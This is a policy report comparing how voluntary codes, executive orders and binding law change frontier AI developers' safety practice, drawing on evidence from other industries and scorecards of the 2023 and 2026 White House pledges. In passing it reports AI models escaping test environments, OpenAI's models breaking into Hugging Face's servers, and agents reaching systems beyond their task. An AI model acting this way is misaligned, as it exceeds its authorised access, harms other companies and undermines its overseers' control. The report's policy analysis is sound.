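# Which policy instruments change frontier AI developers' safety practice: voluntary codes, executive orders and binding law compared

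## The developers, the practices and the three kinds of instrument

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Since 2023, governments have tried to make these companies more careful about severe risks, including help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over an AI system. Governments have used three kinds of instrument: voluntary codes, which companies choose to accept; executive orders, which a head of government issues to the executive branch; and binding law, which a legislature passes and a public authority or court enforces. A developer's safety practice is whatever it does to find and reduce such risks. This report examines which of the three instruments has changed that practice.

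It is hard to tell which kind of instrument changes safety practice because the large developers face all three at once. By autumn 2026 OpenAI, for example, had signed a safety pact at the White House and agreed to let a federal office test its models before release. It also fell under California's frontier AI law and, because it sells in Europe, under the European Union's AI Act. If OpenAI's testing improves, any of these could be the cause, and so could the company's own judgement. Some practices are also older than any of the instruments. OpenAI published a report on the risks and safeguards of its GPT-4 model in March 2023, four months before any company made a safety commitment to the White House.

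Companies also influence governments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a "coevolution" in which the same few companies and many of the same experts took part everywhere. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio backed a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, then chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic wrote its own model rules for legislators while the states were debating theirs. The stricter state bills failed, and those that passed matched what the industry already did. A developer can therefore comply with a new law on its first day without changing anything. Compliance means following an instrument's terms, for whatever reason. An instrument's effect is only the change that would not have happened without it.

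### The main developers

In the United States, the main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. All five signed the White House pact of September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The sixth signatory was Nvidia, which mainly makes AI chips. Microsoft also trains models.

The other large group of developers is in China. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed notable frontier models as of March 2025 from five American developers and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent), but none from a European company. Moonshot AI and Zhipu have since joined the Chinese group. Europe's main developer is Mistral AI, in Paris; Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American firm. European rules for the most capable models therefore mostly affect companies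 based elsewhere that want European customers.

Laws need a more precise threshold than "near the limit of current capability", and most use the amount of computation that went into training, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The EU puts its heaviest duties on models at or above 10^25 operations. California's threshold is 10^26, and most of its duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above the higher threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen between the two thresholds. Developers seldom publish how much computation they used, so the count of three is probably too low.

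### The practices at stake

Seven practices come up again and again in the codes, orders and laws:

- Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model could do in the wrong hands or on its own. Testers might ask it to find and exploit a flaw in a copy of a common operating system.
- Safeguards limit what users can get out of a model. One example is a filter that blocks requests for ways to make a virus more contagious.
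- Protection of model weights guards the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a developer might require two employees to approve every transfer of the file.
- Monitoring of internal use covers models that the developer's own staff run, often before the public has them. A second model might read the logs of AI agents at work on the company's code and alert an engineer when one tries to reach a system outside its task.
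- Outside evaluation puts the testing in other hands. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office, has agreements to examine models from five developers before release.
- Incident reports inform an authority or the public that something went wrong, for instance that a model got out of its test environment and entered another company's servers.
- Decisions to delay or withhold a model are the costliest practice for the developer. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, after the model had shown that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself.

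Developers have taken up these practices unevenly. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, found in its 2025 index that only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to biological or cyber terrorism. A test also reduces risk only if its result can change a decision. Ee and O'Brien made this point in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* about the 2023 White House commitments, in which companies promised to have people attack their models to find dangers but did not say how the findings would affect release decisions.

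Developers publish two kinds of document that link these practices. A safety framework sets out in advance which capabilities the developer considers dangerous and what it promises to do when a model reaches them. For example, it might include a commitment not to release a model that could give a novice real help towards a biological weapon until the safeguards have passed a certain test. A system card, also called a model card, is published with a particular model and gives the developer's own account of the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Neither document counts as verification, which requires someone other than the developer to check that a claimed practice exists and works.

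### Voluntary code, executive order and binding law

The three instruments differ in who makes them, whom they bind, who checks and what follows a breach.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | Companies, usually together with a government | Companies that choose to sign, by their word alone | Mostly the developer itself, sometimes an auditor it hires or outside critics | Bad publicity, but no legal penalty of the code's own |
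| Executive order | A head of government | Government agencies, and companies only where existing law gives an agency power over them | The agencies responsible for carrying it out | Whatever penalty the existing law provides, which may be none |
| Binding law | A legislature, or a regulator acting under its authority | Every developer that meets the definition, willing or not | A public authority or a court | Fines, court orders or limits on offering the model |

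A voluntary code carries no legal penalty of its own, but a company that advertises a safety practice and then skips it may face penalties under consumer-protection law.

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, of 2 June 2026, directs officials, including the Treasury Secretary and the director of the National Security Agency, to set up a scheme for testing models within 60 days. Under its terms, nobody can use it to enforce a right against the government in court. An executive order lasts only as long as presidents want it to. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) imposed testing and reporting requirements on frontier AI developers, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025 (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*). Undoing a statute takes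 another vote of the legislature or a court ruling, though federal law can also displace a state statute, which is called preemption.

Legal form can be a poor guide to what a developer has to do. The June 2026 executive order imposes no obligations on developers, so for them it works as a voluntary code. It sets up a voluntary framework through which they can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and it expressly rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence.

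The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, is voluntary to sign but backed by binding law. The AI Act already obliges developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. Those duties are broadly worded, and the Code sets out in detail how to meet them. A developer that refuses to sign must still meet the duties and find another way to show that it has done so.

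Some government action fits none of the three kinds of instrument. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the order that ruled out mandatory licensing, the US government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The directive involved no new statute and was far more coercive than the order.

The September 2026 pact is a voluntary code, although President Trump called it "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities are both names for this pact.

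### How an instrument can alter behaviour

The most obvious way a law can change a developer's practice is through penalties. In the simplest account, a fine deters when its size multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds what the company saves by breaking the rule, so a large fine does little if nobody is equipped to impose it. Private lawsuits add to the expected cost. After OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a class action accused OpenAI of breaking a California computer-access law. According to Duball, the plaintiffs also cite the state's frontier AI law to argue that OpenAI cannot use the model's autonomy as an excuse. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Companies have noticed the risk, but a warning to investors is not evidence that any of them changed a test or a safeguard.

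Concern for reputation can partly hold a company to its promise without a court, provided that outsiders can compare the promise with the conduct. Secrecy weakens this pressure in a voluntary scheme, because journalists and customers can hardly shame a company for breaking terms they have never seen. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House finished the framework under the June order by its August deadline but would not disclose the contents. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished in September.

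Information alone may also change what a developer does, by revealing a danger it had missed. American officials gave the leading companies cybersecurity briefings in 2023, according to Ee and O'Brien, and the June 2026 order allows agencies to share the results of classified tests with developers. Information also flows the other way. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and recommended incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and legal cover for outside testers. They thought regulators could sometimes use their existing powers to deal with the harms that came to light.

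A common safety standard is valuable because developers compete. Careful testing takes time, and a developer that delays a model alone may lose customers to one that does not. If every rival accepts the same rule, each risks less by being cautious. A voluntary code can achieve this only to the extent that companies join. Five days after the July 2023 commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to develop shared safety practices, but the other three companies that had made the commitments (Amazon, Meta and Inflection) were not founding members. Developers covered by a law cannot opt out, though the law does not constrain rivals outside its scope.

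Finally, governments control access to things that developers want. The EU can make compliance a condition of selling to its market. The US government is a large customer, and *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described technology companies offering safety ideas to the administration to keep receiving federal contracts. This pressure needs no code, order or new law. It makes it harder to assign credit, because a company that signs a voluntary code to protect its contracts is not acting on the code alone.

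### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Instrument | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Safety commitments by seven companies to the White House | Voluntary code |
| July 2023 | China's interim measures for generative AI services | Binding law |
| October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | Executive order |
| October 2023 | Hiroshima Process code of conduct, from the G7 countries | Voluntary code |
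| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary code |
| June 2024 | EU AI Act | Binding law |
| December 2024 | South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force from January 2026 | Binding law |
| January 2025 | Revocation of Executive Order 14110 | Executive order |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary code under a binding law |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53, in force from January 2026 | Binding law |
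| December 2025 | US order against state AI laws | Executive order |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Binding law |
| June 2026 | US order on early government access to models | Executive order creating a voluntary scheme |
| June 2026 | US export directive on two Anthropic models | Executive action under existing law |
| September 2026 | White House pact with six companies | Voluntary code |
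| By October 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | Binding law |

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no statute on frontier models. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Later that month, Duball described Congress as at an impasse. The American statutes written specifically for frontier developers are therefore those of California, New York and Illinois, the three states that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) examines.

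## How to judge whether an instrument changed practice

Separating an instrument's effect from mere compliance takes five steps, shown here for outside testing of models:

1. Name one observable practice. Nobody can check whether a company "takes safety seriously". Anyone with access to the records can check whether an outside group tested each flagship model for help with biological weapons before release. It is best to fix the practice in advance, because somebody who looks through enough practices afterwards will find one that improved.
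2. Record the practice before the instrument. For outside testing, this means reading the system cards of earlier models and asking the testers which models they examined, and for how long.
3. Observe the same practice afterwards, by the same definition. If an outside test used to mean six weeks of access and now means three days, a count of tests will miss the decline.
4. Estimate what would have happened without the instrument. Nobody can observe this directly, so it is the hardest step.
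5. Check whether the change lasts. A company may commission an outside test for its first release under a new law, while journalists are watching, and skip it for the fourth.

Companies prepare for laws they expect, which makes it hard to choose a date for the "before" measurement. For California's SB 53, a baseline from December 2025, just before the law took effect, would include developers' early preparations and so understate the law's effect. A baseline from early 2024 avoids this problem but adds nearly two years in which other causes could have changed practice, among them the Seoul commitments, the EU's AI Act and much more capable models. No date avoids both problems, but trying several would show whether the result depends on the choice. Developers may well have prepared early for SB 53, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety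 frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### Four levels of evidence

A new safety framework and a cancelled release are both evidence of change, but they are not equally good evidence that anyone is safer.

| Level | What an observer might find | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Published text | A safety framework that promises a test for biological-weapons help | Whether anyone runs the test |
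| Internal process | Staff who run the test on every model and report the result to a named executive | Whether a bad result changes anything |
| Altered decision | A delayed release, a withheld model or a halted training run | Whether the decision reduced the danger |
| Lower risk | Fewer or milder incidents, or less help for would-be attackers | Whether the instrument was the cause |

Most public evidence about AI developers' safety practice is text they publish, which they can improve without changing what they do. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that xAI had thresholds for dangerous capabilities but no procedure linking a breach to the decision to deploy, so the thresholds were not binding. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews models, but the company's leaders can override it. Published text can also understate a developer's practice, since a developer may protect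 its model weights very well and, for good security reasons, publish almost nothing about how.

A changed decision is better evidence because the company gives something up by making it. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos in April 2026 counts as a changed decision, whatever the reason for it.

Lower risk is the ultimate goal, but it is the hardest effect to observe because the worst outcomes are rare. A year without an AI-assisted biological attack is little evidence that a law passed that year worked, since earlier years had no such attack either. Researchers in other fields with this problem have measured more frequent events instead. For AI, they could measure how often outside testers get past a safeguard or a model gets out of its test environment.

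### Four attribution tests

The simplest test is timing. If a practice stayed the same for years and changed just after an instrument was introduced, the instrument may be the cause, but so may something else that happened at the same time. A developer that adds cybersecurity tests in the month a law takes effect may be responding to the law, or to a new model that is good at breaking into computers. Timing can also hide a real effect, when companies change early because they expect the law.

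A stronger test compares firms that an instrument covers with firms that it does not. The estimate is a difference between two differences:

effect = (covered firms after − covered firms before) − (uncovered firms after − uncovered firms before)

Subtracting the change among uncovered firms from the change among covered firms removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as better testing tools. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the instrument. Voluntary codes break that assumption because companies choose whether to sign, and those that do may have already planned to improve or may have the most need to protect their reputations. If uncovered firms copy the covered ones, the difference between them shrinks, and the instrument can look useless even though it has changed the whole industry. It is also easy to mistake which firms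 are covered. The AI Act covers the American companies that ranked above Mistral in the 2026 index as well as Mistral itself, so Mistral's last place doesn't count against European law.

Evidence can also come from the company itself, which knows things that outsiders do not. An internal memo from the time of the decision that gave a legal deadline as the reason for a new test would be strong evidence. Public statements are much weaker evidence, because a company has a reason to credit its own values if it opposes further regulation, or to blame a law for every cost if it wants that law relaxed. The Future of Life Institute reported in its 2026 index that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

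Finally, governments sometimes revoke an instrument, as President Trump did with Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. If developers drop a practice soon afterwards, the order was probably the reason they followed it, unless something else changed at the same time, such as competition becoming fiercer. If they keep the practice, the result is ambiguous, because the order may never have mattered, it may have made a habit of something they first did reluctantly, or another instrument may have replaced it.

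### The tests at work in other industries

American chemical companies started a voluntary code, Responsible Care, in October 1989. Public trust in the industry had collapsed, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The industry's main trade association required every member to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices but no emissions targets. Companies graded their own progress and didn't have to let outsiders check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

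King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that facilities must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. They chose routine emissions because accidents were too rare to be informative. For each facility, they added up releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with what a plant of that size in the same branch of the industry would normally emit.

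Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. Because of this self-selection, a simple comparison of members' and non-members' pollution would make the code look harmful even if it did nothing. King and Lenox therefore compared rates of improvement, and found that members improved more slowly than non-members. They then compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. This removes any fixed difference between firms, but relies only on firms that joined late or left early. In this comparison the gap was no longer statistically significant, and firms did not noticeably change their behaviour after joining or leaving. The firms that left also provide a small test of what happens when the code no longer applies. The safe reading is that the code did not make its members improve faster, but the evidence that it slowed them down is weak.

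In King and Lenox's main firm-level estimate, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members after the code began, but by only about 2 among members. Timing alone would have suggested that the code worked, because the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the study period and its yearly rate of improvement rose after the code began. King and Lenox suggested that the code may have turned public attention towards the companies that stayed outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the code's effect on the industry as a whole.

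Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discussed three weaknesses of such schemes: poor performers join for protection, members adopt the outward form but skimp on the work, and others benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the chemical industry replied to critics that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification. The 2000 results apply only to the version without outside checks.

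Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to regulate themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

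Comparing only companies that made the promise avoids the selection bias of comparing joiners with non-joiners, but some selection bias remains because regulators do not choose at random whom to watch. The result also makes it harder to credit a voluntary code alone. If companies keep their promises mainly when regulators are watching, a code's success may depend on the law behind it, and the same code might fail in a country without that law.

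The best evidence on mandatory disclosure comes from drinking water. In 1996 Congress required American community water systems to tell their customers every year about any breach of water-quality standards, starting with breaches in 1998. Systems with at least 10,000 customers had to mail the report to households. Smaller ones could publish it in a local newspaper or, if they were very small, provide it on request. Because the law set each system's obligations based on its size, this evidence avoids the self-selection problem found in the chemical study.

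Bennear and Olmstead's *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008) used data on 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Before the rule, a large supplier there broke a standard about once every two years, according to their *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*. Having to mail the report cut total violations by 30 to 44 per cent and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent.

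Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the exercise nationwide, using data on 46,900 water systems from 1990 to 2001. They matched systems above each size threshold with similar ones below it, by region, ownership, water source and past violations. In the raw averages at the 500-customer threshold, health violations after 1998 fell by 0.023 per system per year among systems that had to publish a report and rose by 0.016 among the matched smaller systems. The difference, 0.039, is about 31 per cent of the larger systems' starting level of 0.127. With fuller statistical controls, the estimated reduction was around 33 per cent.

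Baker and colleagues also checked several ways the result could mislead. Earlier trends in the two groups were roughly parallel, as the method requires, and the improvement lasted for at least the first four years. Water systems had not simply added more disinfectant, which kills bacteria but creates other regulated chemicals. The researchers could not rule out that some systems timed their sampling to miss violations, a practice earlier research had documented. Federal auditors also estimated that states reported only 76 per cent of health violations to the national database. A disclosure rule gives companies a reason to record fewer violations as well as to commit fewer, and the data may not show which they did.

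It is less certain why disclosure worked than that it worked. Bennear and Olmstead at first favoured political pressure as the explanation, because suppliers expected complaints from customers and acted to avoid them. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything from writing the reports, since they already had to send the same information to the state. In the national data, however, the effect did not vary with customers' income, race or politics, as it might have if complaints were driving it. Baker and colleagues therefore leaned towards the explanation that suppliers had learned from reporting and improved their internal processes. For AI law, this means that safety reports have to be public if they work through public pressure, but a confidential report to a regulator might achieve much of the benefit if they work by making a company measure itself.

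### Why AI developers are harder to study

With nine companies instead of 46,900 water systems, it is hard to rule out chance and coincidence. Suppose a law covers five developers and not the other four, and all five improve more than any of the four. If the law had no effect and the companies were otherwise alike, that exact split would occur by chance only once in 126 times. But if the five are American and the others are Chinese and French, nationality, wealth or access to chips could explain the pattern as well as the law could, and more data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

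Firms that the instruments don't cover make a poor comparison group, because they are smaller and build less capable models with fewer dangers to manage. Water suppliers just above and just below a size threshold were easier to compare because they did much the same job.

AI also lacks a shared measure of results. King and Lenox had yearly figures for toxic releases from almost the entire industry, and noted that a study like theirs would be nearly impossible in many other industries. The water rule worked alongside legal limits for some 90 contaminants, so a violation meant the same thing in every town. A frontier developer largely chooses its own danger thresholds and tests. These also change as models improve, which makes results hard to compare over time. Baker and colleagues avoided a similar problem by ending their study in 2001, because new water standards would have complicated the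 comparison.

Water suppliers are also local monopolies, and half of those in the national study were publicly owned. They lose few customers by spending more on treatment. AI developers compete for customers, so a disclosure duty that was enough for water suppliers may not be enough for them.

The main remaining method is to study single decisions closely, establishing who knew about a test result, when they knew it, which rule they thought applied, and what they did next. Bommasani and colleagues accept that AI policy cannot wait for the kind of trials used in medicine. They would also draw on case comparisons, simulations and adversarial testing, and they recommend "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that also produce the information needed to judge later rules. For example, a duty to report incidents may change no company's behaviour at first, but it creates a record that researchers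 can use to measure the effect of the next law.

### Two public scorecards

Two organisations already score developers regularly. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026, using evidence up to 3 June. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for systems that could match or exceed human abilities), governance and information sharing. Staff collect public documents and send each company a survey. Seven outside experts then give letter grades in the domains they know, deciding for themselves which indicators matter most. The institute converts the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A, averages them within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores.

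| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Score | Overall, December 2025 | Risk assessment, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | D | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D- | D |
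| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F | F |

The ranking is a reasonable guide to which companies document serious safety work, but a poor guide to what caused that work. Three of the ten indicators for information sharing record whether a company took part in the Hiroshima reporting scheme, signed the EU Code of Practice or made the Seoul commitments. A company therefore gets credit for signing a code before it has carried out any of the code's commitments, so using the score to test those codes would be partly circular. Another indicator rewards support for an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reject that policy position and still test its models well.

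Changes in grade between editions need similar care. xAI fell from a D to an F, but in the same half-year the institute added indicators for safety incidents and military use, a new expert joined the panel, and xAI did not return the survey. Its conduct may also have got worse, but readers cannot tell from the overall grade how much each of these contributed to the fall.

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume they are truthful. It cannot see how much they spend on protecting model weights, and it often cannot tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. Similar limits apply to any score built from public documents, including the scores researchers gave companies for their 2023 White House commitments.

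News coverage can overstate what changes in written commitments show about practice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index's July edition as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The index does show that four leading companies weakened or dropped written promises to pause development, but comparing the texts cannot show whether any of them would have paused under the old wording.

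The other scorecard, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), measures only how much developers disclose, on 100 indicators. Its latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies, several of them well behind the frontier. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their own models, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The index team prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

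The average score was 40 out of 100, which Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) called a significant fall from the year before. Part of that fall may be due to changes in the measurement, because the team added new indicators, made several old ones stricter and included companies it had not scored before.

Differences between companies within one edition are more informative. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored only 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* argued that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. The December 2025 scores could serve as a baseline for California's law because they date from just before it took effect, although they already include any early preparation.

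The index measures openness about many things besides severe risk, including training data and environmental impact. Even on safety, a developer scores higher for describing its safeguards whether or not they work, so a company that documents weak safeguards can outscore a competitor that has strong ones but doesn't disclose them.

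## Voluntary pledges to the White House, 2023 and 2026

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. These were the first major commitments that leading AI companies had made to any government. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

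Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 signatories against all eight commitments. The right-hand column gives the average score for each.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | To have staff and outside experts attack their models in search of dangers, including help with weapons and the ability to self-copy | 35% |
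| Information sharing | To exchange warnings about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other | 53% |
| Model weights | To store unreleased weights securely, limit access and watch for insider threats | 17% |
| Third-party reporting | To reward outsiders who find weaknesses | 34% |
| Content provenance | To make AI-generated sound and images identifiable | 92% |
| Public reporting | To publish models' capabilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
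| Research on societal risks | To work on safety, bias, privacy and child protection | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | To support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and to help train students and workers | 35% |

The July version covered only future models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. Read strictly, it did not apply to a company that never overtook GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

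Ee and O'Brien noticed other gaps soon after the announcement. Companies promised to release model weights "only when intended", but did not commit to any particular procedure for deciding when to do so. The promise to label AI-generated content did not cover text.

The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force. The White House set up no monitor to check whether they did, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies did not promise to tell the public what they had done.

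### What the signatories could show by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Red-teaming, for example, became three questions: whether the company tested its models itself, whether it brought in outside experts, and whether the tests covered every risk on the White House's list. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, which made 480 decisions. They accepted only evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports.

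The two scorers initially agreed on 76 per cent of the decisions and settled the rest with their co-authors. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so the scores involve a fair amount of judgement. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. For example, a promise to "protect children" is too vague to score easily. They gave Meta the point for working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

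Wang and colleagues reported an average score of 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The average somewhat overstates how well the companies did. Half of them made no audio or image models and so got full marks for content provenance without doing anything. Leaving out the four provenance indicators lowers the average to about 47 per cent. All 16 companies also got a point for describing what their models can do, which any company selling a product would do without a pledge.

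The results were weaker on severe risks. Only Anthropic and OpenAI documented red-teaming that covered all the listed dangers. They were also the only two to earn the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) examine their models.

Several companies had published accounts of how they kept the commitments, and Wang and colleagues did not always accept them. Meta counted its public model documentation as information sharing, but the scorers were looking for something beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws, but did not specify that they covered its AI systems.

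### The 17 per cent score for protecting model weights

Three indicators covered model weights: a secure environment, limits on which staff can reach the weights, and a programme to detect insider threats. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of them, and Amazon and Google met one. The other 11 companies scored zero:

average = (3 × 67% + 2 × 33% + 11 × 0%) ÷ 16 ≈ 17%

Most companies showed none of what they had promised, and the five that scored above zero averaged about 53 per cent, so hardly any company was close to the overall average. The paper is slightly inconsistent about these scores, because its score tables credit Palantir with all three practices, which would leave ten companies at zero and raise the overall average to 23 per cent.

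A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company with good protection may not have disclosed it for security reasons. Some of the 11 companies largely did not develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Meta had published the weights of some of its most advanced models, so it only had to protect the unreleased ones.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged the security argument, but replied that at least one company had met each of the three indicators. Anthropic had disclosed an insider-risk programme, and OpenAI and Microsoft had described secure research environments and access controls. If those companies could safely disclose that much, others probably could too, which is a good answer to the claim that companies have to stay silent. But a company's silence doesn't show that its security was weak, so 17 per cent is best read as a measure of how much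 the public could check.

### Did the pledge change these companies?

The study cannot show directly whether the pledge changed what companies did, because it measured them only once. It has no baseline from before July 2023, and its automated search covered what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", so a practice that began months before the pledge could still earn a point. The study also scored only signatories, which excluded companies such as xAI whose records might have shown what companies did without a pledge.

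The scores do show who did well:

| When they signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023, members of the Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67% | 74% |
| July 2023, not a member | Inflection | 37% |
| September 2023, not members | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 45% |
| July 2024, not a member | Apple | 13% |

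The July 2023 group averaged 69 per cent, well above the September group. The extra two months hardly explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suggested that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

Inflection's score supports that view, though it is only one case. The company signed as early as OpenAI did but scored no better than the later signatories. The companies that scored well were the large frontier developers, for whom the White House had written the commitments. Some of them were already doing part of what they promised. OpenAI, for example, had published its report on GPT-4's risks in March 2023.

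Two changes are more plausibly effects of the pledges. One is the creation of the Frontier Model Forum. The signatories promised to set up or join a body for sharing safety standards, and four of them founded the Forum five days later. They had probably planned it before they signed, but the White House's support may still have helped. Ee and O'Brien noted that researchers had worried antitrust law might limit safety cooperation between companies, and that official endorsement could ease this worry. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024.

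The other is the access that OpenAI and Anthropic gave to the AI Safety Institute. The institute did not exist when they made the pledge, so this practice was certainly new. But President Biden had issued his executive order on AI in the meantime, and 14 of the 16 signatories earned no point for sharing information with the government. If the pledge alone had been enough, more of them should have shared information.

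The companies' own accounts add a little evidence, though they are weak evidence of what caused a change. For the first anniversary of the pledge, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues summarised the result as evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and spending on safety research, with less evidence of information sharing or outside reporting.

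President Trump revoked the executive order but not the commitments, so researchers also cannot study what happens when the pledge is removed. The scores most likely reflect that the companies already doing most of this work signed first, and that the pledge added some cooperation among them. The pledge may have had larger effects that nobody recorded.

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments define what counts as keeping them, fit each company's place in the industry, and let the public verify the results. Companies could, for instance, publish a report six months after signing on what they had changed because of the commitment. Such reports would have supplied some of the evidence missing for the 2023 pledges. Anthropic came closest to this with a web page that matched each of its promises to the actions it had taken.

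### The accord of September 2026

The second White House pledge had fewer signatories and a much shorter text. On 29 September 2026, after several incidents in which AI models had escaped their test environments, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after his preferred term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. xAI is part of Musk's company SpaceX, so some later reports list SpaceX as the signatory. All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments.

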